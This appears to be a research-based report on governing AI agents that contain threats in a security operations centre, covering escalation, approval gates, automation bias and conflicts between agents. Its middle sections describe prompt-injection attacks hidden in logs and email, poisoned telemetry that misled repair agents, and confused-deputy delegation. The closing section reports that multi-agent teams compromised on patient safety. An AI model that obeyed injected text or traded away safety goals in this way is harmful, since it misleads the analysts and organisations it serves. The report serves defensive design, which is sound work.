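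Meanwhile, the agent can take a narrower action by blocking traffic from this computer to the one outside address. Suppose a wrong block costs 500 by interrupting a backup, while a correct one averts half of the expected loss, or 70,000. Blocking is better than doing nothing if the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.7%. If the grant covers such a block, the agent should apply it at once and ask the incident lead whether to isolate the computer, since the block is only a temporary measure until the lead answers.

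### Whether to hold or act by default

When the checks don't settle the question and no narrower action is available, the SOC needs a default for whether to act, and attackers can exploit either choice.

If the agent always waits when telemetry is missing, an intruder can prevent containment by stopping the sensors. Waiting therefore protects the attackers who are best at hiding their activity. ASD's ACSC notes that attackers alter or delete logs to do this, and did so in Volt Typhoon, a campaign by Chinese state-sponsored hackers.

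If the agent always acts, an attacker can provoke it into shutting down the organisation's own systems. This attacker-induced containment needs only enough false evidence to cross the threshold. Enriquez's test, described earlier, provoked Defender in this way. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, reports a similar weakness in AI agents that maintain software systems, where attackers can manipulate the telemetry the agents rely on. Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, summarises one result, in which false data led an agent that was trying to repair a system to replace a program with an older, vulnerable version.

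A silent sensor is also evidence of an attack, but the strength of that evidence depends on the machine. Suppose an alert has an 8% probability of being real and 40% of intruders silence the sensor on a machine they reach. If 5% of healthy laptops are silent at any moment because people have closed them, silence is eight times as likely during an attack, and it raises the probability that the alert is real to about 41%. Servers are rarely switched off, so perhaps only 0.5% of healthy ones are silent. Silence is then 80 times as likely during an attack, and it raises the probability to about 87%.

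These figures assume that nobody is silencing sensors to provoke a response. The number of machines affected helps distinguish an intrusion from a fault. If one server stops reporting after a suspicious sign-in, that suggests an intruder on it. If 50 servers stop reporting in the same minute, a broken log collector or a network fault is more likely, and isolating all 50 would turn a monitoring failure into an outage.

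A silent sensor may also be unable to carry out an isolation order, so the SOC may have to contain the machine from outside.

The system should usually isolate an ordinary laptop on moderate evidence, even if some telemetry is missing. If an attacker faked the evidence, one person loses a few hours, and an hourly limit on isolations prevents the attacker from disconnecting the whole office the same way. For a shared server, a narrower action and a call to its owner are better, because both a successful attack and a false isolation would affect many people.

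A domain controller that stops sending logs should trigger an urgent call even without another alert. The SOC can restrict the functions an intruder would use while keeping sign-ins working. If an infusion pump or furnace controller stops sending logs, the agent should hold off on acting and call the staff who run the equipment. They can see what the equipment is doing without the logs, and cutting its connection could cause physical harm.

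Setting defaults by asset leaves an attacker with less to gain from planting false evidence or cutting off monitoring data. False evidence can take a few laptops offline, while cutting off a server's monitoring data leads a person to investigate, provided that someone responds to the alert.

### Instructions hidden in logs and email

Prompt injection uses hidden text that may cause an agent to dismiss an attack or contain a machine that is not compromised. The attacker does not need access to the SOC, because a single request to a public website can carry both the attack and the text meant for the agent, and the website's log records them together. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar route through email, in which phishing messages cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

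*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested such attacks on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, using synthetic logs. Crude orders to ignore its instructions never made the model label a malicious event as harmless. Text written to look like a note from security staff succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defences. OpenSec likewise found that text resembling ordinary SOC material worked better than crude orders.

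Summaries were the most vulnerable. Without defences, text that imitated the log's formatting distorted 96% of them, usually by making the model omit the attack or play it down. The model almost never called the event harmless outright, so a SOC that checked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all these failures. Such summaries could also mislead an analyst who reads nothing else before approving or rejecting an action.

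Provenance labels, which show where each piece of data came from, help somewhat. Pandey and Bhujang marked each log field and told the model to treat its contents as untrusted data. This cut the success rate of the fake staff notes from 68% to 15%, but text imitating the log's formatting still distorted 75% of summaries. Their strongest defence restricted the model to fixed answers and reduced the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but the labels depend on the model following an instruction.

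Software outside the model can enforce labels more reliably. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe FIDES, a system that blocks a privileged action if untrusted data influenced it. Applied strictly, that rule would stop most automatic containment, because nearly all security telemetry records something an attacker could have done.

A more practical rule separates fields an attacker writes from fields the organisation's systems write. For example, the attacker chooses a file name or an attempted username, while the directory server records which account signed in and when. Text from the attacker could start an investigation, but only fields written by trusted systems could justify containing a target or closing an alert. At least one of those trusted fields should come from outside the suspect machine.

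A SOC can also clean telemetry before the agent reads it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that cleaning based on the data's structure blocked the attacks on software-maintenance agents without harming their normal work. Such cleaning may be harder with email, because an attacker's text has no fixed format and the agent needs to read it to judge the message.

Narrow permissions limit the damage when these defences fail. An agent that reads suspicious emails does not need a credential that can disable accounts. It can pass a recommendation in a fixed format to a separate system that repeats the checks. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping agents from writing to logs, which prevents a manipulated agent from erasing the evidence. Zeltser also recommends limiting what an agent can read, because hidden instructions could make it search mailboxes unrelated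 to the case.

If an agent reads untrusted content, Zeltser would either require approval for every kind of action where a mistake could be seriously harmful or hard to reverse, or set tighter limits on the agent's permissions. SOC agents read such content constantly, so a SOC could let them isolate a few laptops an hour without approval but require approval for actions on servers and important accounts. The approver should see the original records with the attacker's text clearly marked, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's claims.

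## How a case reaches a person, and what happens if nobody answers

An approval requirement protects a server only if the request reaches someone who can judge it in time. The SOC has to decide in advance which cases go to a person, who receives them, and what the agent does if nobody replies. It also needs to know how often its reviewers catch the agent's mistakes, because reviewers in the one randomised trial described here missed about half.

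### When an agent should escalate

An agent can escalate a case for information, for approval or for command. When it escalates for information, it tells a person what it has found or done and carries on. When it escalates for approval, it proposes an action and waits for an answer. When it escalates for command, it hands over the whole response and then acts only on a person's orders.

The difference between a notice, a request for approval and a request to take command matters most when nobody answers. A notice about an isolated laptop can wait until morning, but a request for approval needs a time-out rule. If nobody takes command, the agent must keep calling other people, because it has no authority to run the response itself.

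| Trigger | Example | Purpose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of an attack is in the middle band | An unfamiliar sign-in could be an intruder or a travelling employee | Approval | Analyst on duty |
| The target is critical | The evidence points to a domain controller | Approval | Incident lead and system owner |
| The action is outside the grant | The agent may isolate laptops but wants to disable an account | Approval | Someone with the decision right |
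| Sources disagree | The asset list shows a machine as retired, but it is sending data | Approval | Analyst on duty |
| The agent has reached a cap | It wants to isolate a sixth laptop within an hour | Approval, or command if the number keeps growing | Incident lead |
| The case has legal or public consequences | Customer data have left the network | Command | Incident lead, who brings in lawyers and press staff |

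A case also goes to a person when an agent's action fails. Under *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, an agent that isolates a computer then checks its status in the EDR tool and tries to connect to it from a test machine. If the computer still responds, the agent passes the case to an analyst. Under the same rules, the agent notifies the help desk whenever it disables an account, so the person who takes the employee's call already knows the reason.

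### One request at three in the morning

Suppose that at 3 am a program on a shared file server starts renaming hundreds of files a minute, as ransomware does. A new backup tool might do the same, and the agent estimates the probability of an attack at 60%. The agent is allowed to isolate workstations, but only the incident lead can approve isolating a server.

The agent pages the lead by telephone and sends the night analyst a copy for information. The page should not depend on the company's sign-in system, which the intruder may control.

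The request names the server, the proposed action and the way to reverse it. It lists the services that would stop, the evidence for and against an attack, and any missing data. It also gives the alternatives, which here are to stop one account from changing files or to leave the server alone. It states the deadline and what the agent will do if nobody answers by then.

Yaich and colleagues point out that SOC analysts and business staff work from different information and can draw different conclusions from the same data. A server's owner therefore needs to know that payroll will stop, while an analyst needs the list of running programs. Both need a link to the original records. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study, covering 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by AI often omitted critical details or added errors.

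Doubts can also disappear when a person passes a case on. If the night analyst retypes the agent's findings for the incident lead and leaves out the 60% probability, the lead will think the evidence is stronger than it is. Sending the probability and a list of the missing data in fixed fields, which nobody has to retype, would help prevent this.

If the lead doesn't acknowledge the page within two minutes, the agent calls a deputy. Sophos recommends that its customers name several contacts in case one doesn't respond. Acknowledging a page and making a decision need separate deadlines. Sophos's optional rule for unanswered calls applies only if no contact acknowledges a call, so if a contact picks up and promises to ring back, the rule doesn't apply even though nobody has made a decision.

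The lead's answer should apply only to this action on this server and should expire. ISACA's *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here* describes an emerging practice in which an agent stops before a high-risk operation and asks a person for a cryptographic signature. The signature shows who approved the action, but not whether that person read the evidence.

Organisations can settle much of this routing beforehand. Critical Start (2024), a managed security provider, gives customers a form for setting when its SOC contacts them, which actions it takes by default, which devices those actions cover and what conditions must be met first.

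### Three rules for when time runs out

If nobody answers by the deadline, the agent can hold off, carry out the proposed action, or take a temporary, narrower action. The best choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much can still be saved.

These figures are invented, as before. Wrongly isolating the server costs 200,000. Isolating it at 3 am could avert a loss of 500,000, but ransomware reduces that amount by 50,000 every minute, so 300,000 is left when the request times out after four minutes. The narrower action, stopping the suspect account from changing files, costs 20,000 if wrong and averts 70% of the remaining loss if right. The table gives the expected cost of each rule from the timeout onwards.

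| Probability of an attack | Hold | Isolate the server | Restrict the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90,000 | 140,000 | 41,000 |
| 60% | 180,000 | 80,000 | 62,000 |
| 90% | 270,000 | 20,000 | 83,000 |

With these costs, holding is best if the probability is below about 9%, restricting the account is best between about 9% and 67%, and isolating the server is best above that.

If nobody has written a time-out rule, the system usually holds the action until someone answers. This avoids false containment, but it leaves an intruder free to operate for the rest of the night.

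A rule to act if nobody answers in time is a form of advance approval, so the accountable person should record it in the grant. Sophos's setup page for customers with several sites describes such a rule as part of Collaborate mode. An attacker could exploit this kind of rule by planting false evidence at 3 am, when nobody would be awake to refuse.

A temporary restriction needs an end time, or people may forget it. But the restriction should not lapse while the request is unanswered, since that would let the intruder resume. The agent can renew it and keep calling.

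The cost of a mistake also depends on the time of day. If someone is certain to check the server by six and the staff arrive at eight, wrongly isolating it might cost 20,000 instead of 200,000. Isolating would then be the cheapest choice at all three probabilities. The lower figure would not apply to a hospital that uses the server all night.

The same reasoning helps set the deadline. At a 60% probability, each extra minute of waiting costs 30,000 on average. An answer within that minute would save 80,000 on average by preventing a wrong isolation. So waiting another minute before isolating the server is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer in that minute is above about 38%.

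If its grant allows, the agent should restrict the account as soon as it sends the request. This small step reduces the expected loss to 9,000 a minute, so a 13% chance of an answer is enough to justify waiting another minute. The incident lead then has time to wake up and read the evidence.

### How well analysts catch an agent's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion too readily. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested for it with 167 professional analysts and Microsoft's agent for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, but the analysts came from outside the company.

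Each analyst judged 25 real emails. One group of 52 worked without the agent. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and Bono told them roughly how often such verdicts were correct. A third group of 59 received the emails in the order the agent set but did not know an agent was involved.

The agent had classified all of these emails correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue. One was a malicious email that the agent appeared to clear, and the other was a harmless email that it appeared to call malicious.

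| Email and agent's verdict | What the analyst did | With the agent's verdict | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Missed the threat | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, correctly identified | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |

Seeing a wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts far more likely to miss a threat. Some deference was reasonable, because Bono had told them that about 95% of such verdicts were right. But that deference removed much of the protection that a second opinion should give.

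The trial was too small to show whether analysts rubber-stamped the agent's "malicious" verdicts. Bono concludes that they did not, because the two groups did not differ significantly on those verdicts. But with only one planted error of each kind per analyst, seeing a wrong "malicious" verdict could do anything from reducing mistakes by about 13 percentage points to increasing them by 25.

For containment, the 54% figure is more troubling than the difference between the groups. A request to isolate a computer resembles a "malicious" verdict, and analysts agreed with more than half of the wrong "malicious" verdicts. Much of the problem was the difficulty of the task, since analysts without the agent did little better. Approving an isolation differs from judging an email, and a SOC can't assume that its own reviewers would score the same.

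Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when they checked only the emails the agent had flagged as malicious. About 83% of that gain came from skipping the rest. Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it classifies as harmless, since analysts mostly agree with its verdicts. But analysts who saw those verdicts still caught 54% of the threats the agent had wrongly cleared, and nobody would check those emails under Bono's recommendation.

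When analysts can choose what to ask an AI, they seem to want help other than verdicts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security provider eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% asked for help with commands, such as explaining what a line of code found on a computer does, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

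These analysts made the decisions themselves, but the study doesn't show that they would resist a verdict they hadn't asked for. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and analysts could not give it confidential data, so it had little basis for judging a case. The analysts had also volunteered, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-4's answers led to better decisions. They advise showing analysts evidence instead of a recommendation, and Bono's results give some reason to try this at an approval gate.

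Practitioners also doubt that language models know enough about the organisation. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 SOC practitioners who had used such models valued them for routine work like reports, but rated incident analysis as not yet feasible. They said this was partly because the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the practitioners' own organisation. A reviewer can supply the organisational knowledge if the SOC sends the request to someone who has it.

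Other studies mostly measure speed. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) compared organisations that adopted Microsoft's Copilot with others that had not. After three months, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster, though the result was barely significant and the first two months showed no clear effect. IT Brief UK reports a benchmark promoted by the vendor Dropzone AI, in which analysts with AI finished two investigations 45% and 61% faster. Faster work could relieve alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts. However, these figures do not measure how many of the AI's errors analysts caught.

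Bono's queue was also too short to show whether analysts start approving by habit. An analyst who has approved 200 correct isolations in a row has learned that reading the evidence doesn't change the decision, and may not read it for the next one. More accurate agents make this problem worse because analysts go longer without seeing a mistake.

### Training a model to choose which cases people see

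Reviewers' attention is limited, so a SOC wants to send them the cases where a person is most likely to improve the decision. A method called learning to defer trains a model to choose those cases. Unlike a confidence threshold, which depends only on the model's confidence, this method can also take into account how well the reviewer is likely to do.

For example, suppose a model has an 80% chance of judging one alert correctly and an analyst has a 95% chance. On a second alert, both have a 55% chance. A confidence threshold would send the analyst the second alert first, because the model's confidence is lower, but the analyst is no more likely than the model to judge it correctly. The analyst's time would be better spent on the first alert.

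Assigning cases also has to account for how much work each analyst can take on. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses learning to defer in fraud detection, where one model raises alerts and a second distributes them among human reviewers with limited time. In a SOC, such a system could learn to send identity cases to one analyst and server cases to another.

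*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that keeps learning from analysts' answers. Four classifiers first vote on an alert's priority, from normal to critical. Another model then accepts that priority or sends the alert to an analyst, whose answer helps train the model. The system also stores each answer and applies it whenever the same alert returns.

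The researchers simulated 12 weeks of work using two public network attack datasets. About 400 alerts arrived every hour. One simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, which took 1 to 4.5 minutes each. They compared their system with the classifiers alone and with a fixed rule that deferred an alert when fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

On the first data set, the classifiers gave 84.1% of critical alerts the right priority, and the fixed rule raised this to 86.4%. The adaptive system processed nearly all the critical alerts and gave 97.7% of those the right priority. It also learned to send fewer alerts to the analyst, going from 16 an hour near the start of the simulation to 10 near the end. The fixed rule had very rarely sent alerts to the analyst, so part of the adaptive system's gain probably came from using more of the analyst's time.

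On the second data set, the adaptive system gave the right priority to every critical alert it processed, compared with about 60% for the fixed rule. However, it processed only 63% of the critical alerts and 10% of alerts overall before the analyst's time ran out. The remaining critical alerts kept the classifiers' priorities, which were right 62.4% of the time. Counting both groups, about 86% of critical alerts received the right priority, which is still a large improvement.

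Jalalvand and colleagues used the correct labels from the data as the simulated analyst's answers, so the analyst never made a mistake. Real analysts with the error rates in Bono's trial would teach the system some of their mistakes, and if it stored their answers, it would repeat each mistake every time the same alert came back. The experiment also tested only judgements of how urgent an alert was, so it does not show that the method can choose which isolations need approval.

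### Whether to approve every action

In 2026, several security executives and writers argued that people should stop approving every action. Witts reported from the RSAC security conference that Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, called human involvement in many defence processes "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". Witts's *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (2026) presents people who micromanage agents as a bottleneck. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands.

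If an agent proposes 200 containment actions a day and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take almost 17 hours, or about two full analyst shifts. Hiring more analysts would shorten the queue but would not make anyone available within 27 seconds.

ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* adds that automation bias defeats such reviews even when there is time for them. It recommends that people audit the rules an agent follows instead of its individual actions. This works well for isolating laptops, where one good rule can cover thousands of similar cases, but less well for a shared server, where the right decision may depend on a fact missing from the rules, such as a payroll run due that morning.

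If people supervise an agent without approving its actions first, they also need a working way to stop it. In the poll ISACA reports, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, and only 32% thought they could do it within an hour. An organisation that dropped approvals without knowing how quickly it could stop the agent would have nothing to replace them.

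The usual advice is to keep human approval for a few consequential actions. Security leaders at the Black Hat conference in August called for human oversight of high-risk actions, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). The analyst Jon Oltsik told SiliconANGLE that organisations must be "much more sensitive to where the human in the loop takes place". *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

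The two positions are closer than they appear in the headlines, since deSouza objected to human involvement in many processes, not all. If only 10 of the 200 daily proposals concern servers or important accounts, a reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each in a little over three hours. That would leave time to call the system's owner, which a five-minute review rarely does. The other 190 would run within limits that people had approved in advance.

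### Testing whether an approval gate catches errors

A low rejection rate proves very little, because reviewers who approve 99% of requests may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. Very fast approvals and unopened evidence suggest that they have stopped reading, but slow reviewers can also be wrong.

A SOC can test the gate directly by planting mistakes, as Bono did. The SOC occasionally sends reviewers a realistic request to isolate a healthy server, and the software discards the request even if they approve it. The gate's catch rate is the share of planted mistakes they reject. If they reject 29 in a row, the SOC can say with 95% confidence that the catch rate is at least about 90%, assuming the planted mistakes resemble real ones.

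The SOC can also show some randomly chosen reviewers the evidence without the agent's recommendation. If they catch more planted mistakes than reviewers who see the recommendation, the recommendation is causing automation bias. The SOC should follow up on rejected requests too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every mistake and let every intruder continue.

The required catch rate depends on the costs. In the earlier example, there is a 50% probability that a server is under a slow attack. A reviewer who caught every mistake would save 100,000 per request on average by preventing wrong isolations. Waiting for the answer costs about 50,000 on average, because a real attack does 100,000 of damage in the meantime. The gate is therefore better than isolating at once only if reviewers catch more than about half of the mistakes.

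If reviewers reject some correct requests, they must catch more mistakes for the gate to be worth the delay. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts rejected 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts. At that rate, reviewers would have to catch about 74% of mistakes, but those analysts caught 46%.

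## When agents, people and system owners disagree

Conflicts over containment are easiest to settle when the rules are agreed in advance. Two programs that control the same machine need a shared record of its state and a rule for which program's command takes priority. People need to know who may overrule whom. The SOC should not release a machine on the word of someone who might be the intruder.

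### Opposite commands for one account

Suppose that in the finance case an identity-protection tool disables the employee's account at 2.10 am. A minute later, a caller answers the help desk's security questions correctly, and the help desk's AI agent re-enables the account. Both programs followed their rules, but the caller could be the intruder, and whether the account is enabled depends only on which command arrived last.

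A directory usually records whether an account is enabled or disabled, but not why. This causes trouble when there are two reasons to disable an account. If an employee left on Friday and a detector found their password in use on Sunday, an analyst who closes the Sunday case and enables the account restores the former employee's access.

A containment record can avoid both problems by listing each hold separately, with its owner, reason and case number. The account becomes usable only when no hold remains. The help desk's agent can reset a password and clear its own holds, but not the SOC's.

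Commands can also conflict when they cover different areas, such as one user's session and a whole section of the network. *PocketAgents* (2026), a design for a library of defence agents, proposes a coordinator to reconcile such commands, but its experiments did not include one.

### How an isolate-and-release loop arises

A security agent and an IT agent can undo each other's work indefinitely.

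| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The security agent finds malware on a server and isolates it |
| 2 | The IT agent's health check fails because the server does not answer |
| 3 | The IT agent treats this as a network fault and restores the connection |
| 5 | The malware connects to its controller, and the security agent isolates the server again |

The cycle repeats every five minutes, so the intruder has a working connection for 24 minutes of every hour. Each agent logs 12 successful actions an hour. A cap on isolations keeps the intruder connected for longer. If the security agent may isolate five times an hour, it uses its last isolation at minute 20, the IT agent restores the connection at minute 23, and the server stays online for the remaining 37 minutes.

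The IT agent's mistake is plausible. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, an account of AI agents in a telecom operator's SOC, warns that agents asked to fix a connection problem often loosen a network rule until the symptom disappears.

Automation produced a similar loop at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025, with no attacker or AI agent involved. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, health checks ran on machines whose network settings had not fully arrived. The checks alternately failed and passed, so the software kept removing healthy machines from service and returning them. This overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity.

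### What stops the loop

A shared containment record stops the loop at minute 2. The IT agent looks up the server, finds that the SOC isolated it on purpose, and opens a ticket instead of repairing the connection. This works only if the security tool blocks any release that bypasses the record. The record can also be wrong, so software should regularly compare it with the machine's actual state.

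A lock briefly gives one program the sole right to change a machine. It prevents two commands from colliding but doesn't end the loop, because the IT agent can wait for the lock to open and then release the server. Only a lasting hold prevents that. Locks should expire in case the program holding one crashes, but the server should stay isolated even after the lock expires.

A delayed program may also resume after its lock expires and carry out an old order. This kind of error started the AWS outage. A program checked that its plan for directing traffic was the newest only when it started work. By the time it applied the plan, another program had installed a newer one, which the old plan overwrote. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, leaving the service with no addresses. The remedy is to number each version of the containment record and have the security tool reject any command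 based on an earlier version.

Repeat-safe commands have the same effect whether they arrive once or several times. "Set this server to isolated" is repeat-safe, while "switch this server's isolation" is not. Each order also needs its own identifier so that the tool can recognise and ignore repeats. Suppose the security agent gets no reply to an isolation order and resends it ten minutes later, after an analyst has released the server. Without the identifier, the tool could isolate the server again. Identifiers prevent such accidental reversals, but they would not stop a loop of conflicting orders, because each order in the loop is new.

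A priority rule stops the loop at minute 3 by barring IT agents from lifting a security hold, however long the server has been unavailable. But for equipment such as an infusion pump or a furnace controller, the rule should keep the equipment connected until the staff who run it decide otherwise.

A rule that every reversal needs a recorded reason stops the loop at minute 3 if the IT agent's only reason is that the server is unreachable. The rule also limits the security agent, which should not isolate a released machine again on evidence that the person who released it has already considered. New malware traffic would justify a second isolation. After two reversals in an hour, both agents should stop changing the server, leave it in the default state for its type, and call a person.

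A related technique, hysteresis, requires stronger evidence to change a state than to keep it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) hypothesises that hysteresis and shared information would keep agents' decisions from swinging back and forth, and that agents could settle more than 95% of their conflicts over resources without a central arbiter. A SOC would still want the remaining conflicts to reach a person.

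### A business owner who wants the server back

*SecODD* (2026), which proposes how to define the conditions in which autonomous cyber defence may operate, describes a hypothetical case of this conflict. An agent detects mass file renaming on a critical server and isolates the server, but the activity is an approved data migration, and a customer-facing service goes down. The paper suggests remedies that include requiring two independent signs of ransomware and lowering the agent's autonomy when it has no information about planned changes.

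The owner of an isolated server will demand its release, while the SOC may still suspect an attack. Suppose each hour offline costs 25,000, an investigator can determine in an hour whether there is an attack, and releasing the server to an active intruder would cost 300,000. Waiting for the investigator is cheaper on average if the probability of an attack is above 25,000/300,000, or about 8%.

The owner can change the decision with evidence about either the probability or the cost of an outage. A record of the migration might lower the probability from 60% to 5%, in which case the SOC should release the server. If the owner shows that an hour offline costs 200,000 because payroll closes at noon, the threshold rises to 67%, and release is cheaper even at 60%. Insisting that the server is important, without either kind of evidence, should not change the decision. A partial release that allows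 only payroll traffic may satisfy both sides.

System owners can accept a risk to their own systems but not to other people's. If an intruder could reach the rest of the network from an owner's server, someone responsible for the whole network should decide whether to accept the risk. The rules below are one way to arrange this, and the time limits are illustrative.

| Who may override | What they may override | For how long | What they record |
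|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst on duty | An agent's action against an ordinary laptop or account | Until the shift ends | The reason and any new evidence |
| Incident lead | Any agent's or analyst's action in the incident | 24 hours, renewable | The reason and the alternatives considered |
| System owner | Isolation of a system from which an intruder could not reach others | Four hours | Acceptance of the risk |
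| Security chief | The incident lead or a system owner | Until the next daily review | The decision and any objections |
| Staff responsible for physical safety | Any action that endangers people | As long as the danger lasts | A call to the SOC as soon as possible |

When an override expires, the agent regains its usual authority over the machine. It should not restore the isolation automatically, because the original evidence may be hours old by then.

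### A provider and its client

Suppose an outside provider disables an administrator's account overnight. At 7 a.m., the client's IT manager re-enables it and complains that the contract covered only laptops. Whether the provider was allowed to disable the account is a separate question from whether an intruder controls it.

The contract and the client's settings determine only whether an action is permitted. If they are unclear, the provider should take only the actions they plainly cover until one of the client's authorised contacts replies. Some attacks will do more damage as a result. A client that finds this unacceptable can widen the provider's authority in writing, but an analyst should not widen it during an incident by reading unclear terms broadly.

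The client may reverse containment on its own systems even when the provider was right, so the provider's software should not disable the account again on the same evidence. The provider should record its objection and telephone a second authorised contact, since an intruder may have made the change in the IT manager's name. The two could also agree in advance to let the provider keep an account disabled for an hour while it confirms who asked for the release.

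### Emergency stops

An emergency stop should block an agent's new commands and cancel those still waiting. It should leave existing containment in place, because releasing every machine at once would let intruders back in. People must still be able to isolate and release machines by hand.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that people be able to interrupt an agent during a task, and that one central service check an agent's authorisation for every request. A SOC with such a service can stop every agent by changing one setting, without relying on agents to obey an instruction. If the service fails, automatic containment stops too, so the SOC needs to protect the service and practise working without it.

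Operators should also be able to stop part of the automation without stopping all of it. AWS engineers ended their loop at 9:36 am by switching off only automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back. They switched it on again at 2:09 pm, after the underlying problem had cleared. A SOC might similarly stop one agent from disabling accounts but let it keep isolating laptops. Any analyst should be able to stop an agent, but only the accountable person should restart it, since a mistaken restart may do more harm than a short pause.

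### When the person overriding may be the intruder

Intruders try to follow and influence the response. According to ITPro's *FBI, CISA seek Scattered Spider victim testimony*, CISA warned that members of the criminal group Scattered Spider often join their victims' incident response calls. They also search Slack, Teams and Exchange to find out whether anyone has noticed them. ITPro's *The Scattered Spider ransomware group is infiltrating Slack and Microsoft Teams* adds that they have created fake identities and taken part in these calls.

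A correct password or a familiar name on a call is therefore not enough to justify a release. The SOC can call the person back on a number stored outside the company's directory, since the intruder may be able to edit the directory. An account involved in the case should not be able to approve its own release. For servers and administrators' accounts, a second person should approve the release from a different device. These checks take several minutes, which is reasonable for a server but too long to spend on every laptop.

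An intruder who controls an analyst's account could press the emergency stop. Requiring two people to press it would prevent this but would delay the stop in a real emergency. A better protection is to telephone several people whenever someone uses the stop. Existing containment stays in place while the stop is in effect, so the intruder gains only a pause in new automatic actions.

### Delegation between agents

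Delegation can give an agent powers that nobody granted it. Suppose a phishing agent may read emails but not disable accounts, and a response agent may disable accounts for any agent that asks. An intruder who hides an instruction in an email could get the phishing agent to ask the response agent to disable an account. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges uses a trusted agent to do what they could not do directly. The log entries would look legitimate because the response agent was allowed to disable the account.

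To prevent this, a delegated command should carry only the permissions that both agents hold. The phishing agent cannot disable accounts, so it cannot order another agent to do so. It can still recommend a lockout, but the response agent must run its own checks and decide under its own permissions.

Separate identities make the rule enforceable. If both agents share a credential, the directory cannot identify which one sent a request. With one identity per agent and workflow, the central service can check every agent in the chain. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and prohibiting unapproved delegation that has no expiry time or record of who granted what to whom.

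An agent's limits also have to cover any agents it creates. If an agent that may isolate five laptops an hour creates ten helpers, each with its own limit of five, the helpers could isolate 50 an hour. The agent and its helpers should share the original limit of five.

### A reviewer agent in a telecom network

In the 5G network that InfoQ describes, one agent proposes containment and another reviews it. The reviewer sends each proposal to fixed rules outside the AI model, and these rules return one of three results: execute, reject or escalate. The order of the rules settles conflicts between them. In the sample policy, a proposal involving a sensitive network element goes to an analyst even if the agent is certain. Containment of other elements proceeds only if it is reversible, the agent's confidence is at least 0.9 and the share of customer traffic at risk is below a limit.

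The design has two weaknesses. The agent that proposes an action also estimates its own confidence and the traffic at risk, so an overconfident agent could get a harmful action through. A SOC could calculate the likely disruption from its asset records instead. The sample rules also conflict with the description, because they reject an action that would affect too much traffic, whereas the description sends it to a person. The intruder can continue if nobody is told that a containment action was rejected.

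The operator reports that detection and response times each fell by about 40%, and that the agents produced more than 80 detection rules. These are internal figures, and they don't include a count of wrongful containments or disputes between agents. In CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), Willem Berroubache of the telecom company Orange said that a platform of the same design was still in development in June and was being rolled out.

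Berroubache's account is more useful for investigating a dispute. Every task keeps one tracking number as it passes from agent to agent, which let the team reconstruct an automated decision in about 15 minutes instead of an estimated day. A SOC could use the same method to explain a decision to an angry system owner. The fixed rules and the list of sensitive machines would also suit most SOCs, but according to InfoQ's article, the platform is unsafe without engineers to maintain the policy. Many smaller SOCs have no such engineers.

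### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Splitting work among agents can leave the result unchecked. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single models. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used five Claude models to investigate why.

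In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A SOC therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave from how its model behaves as a single agent, or from how a team performed on another task.

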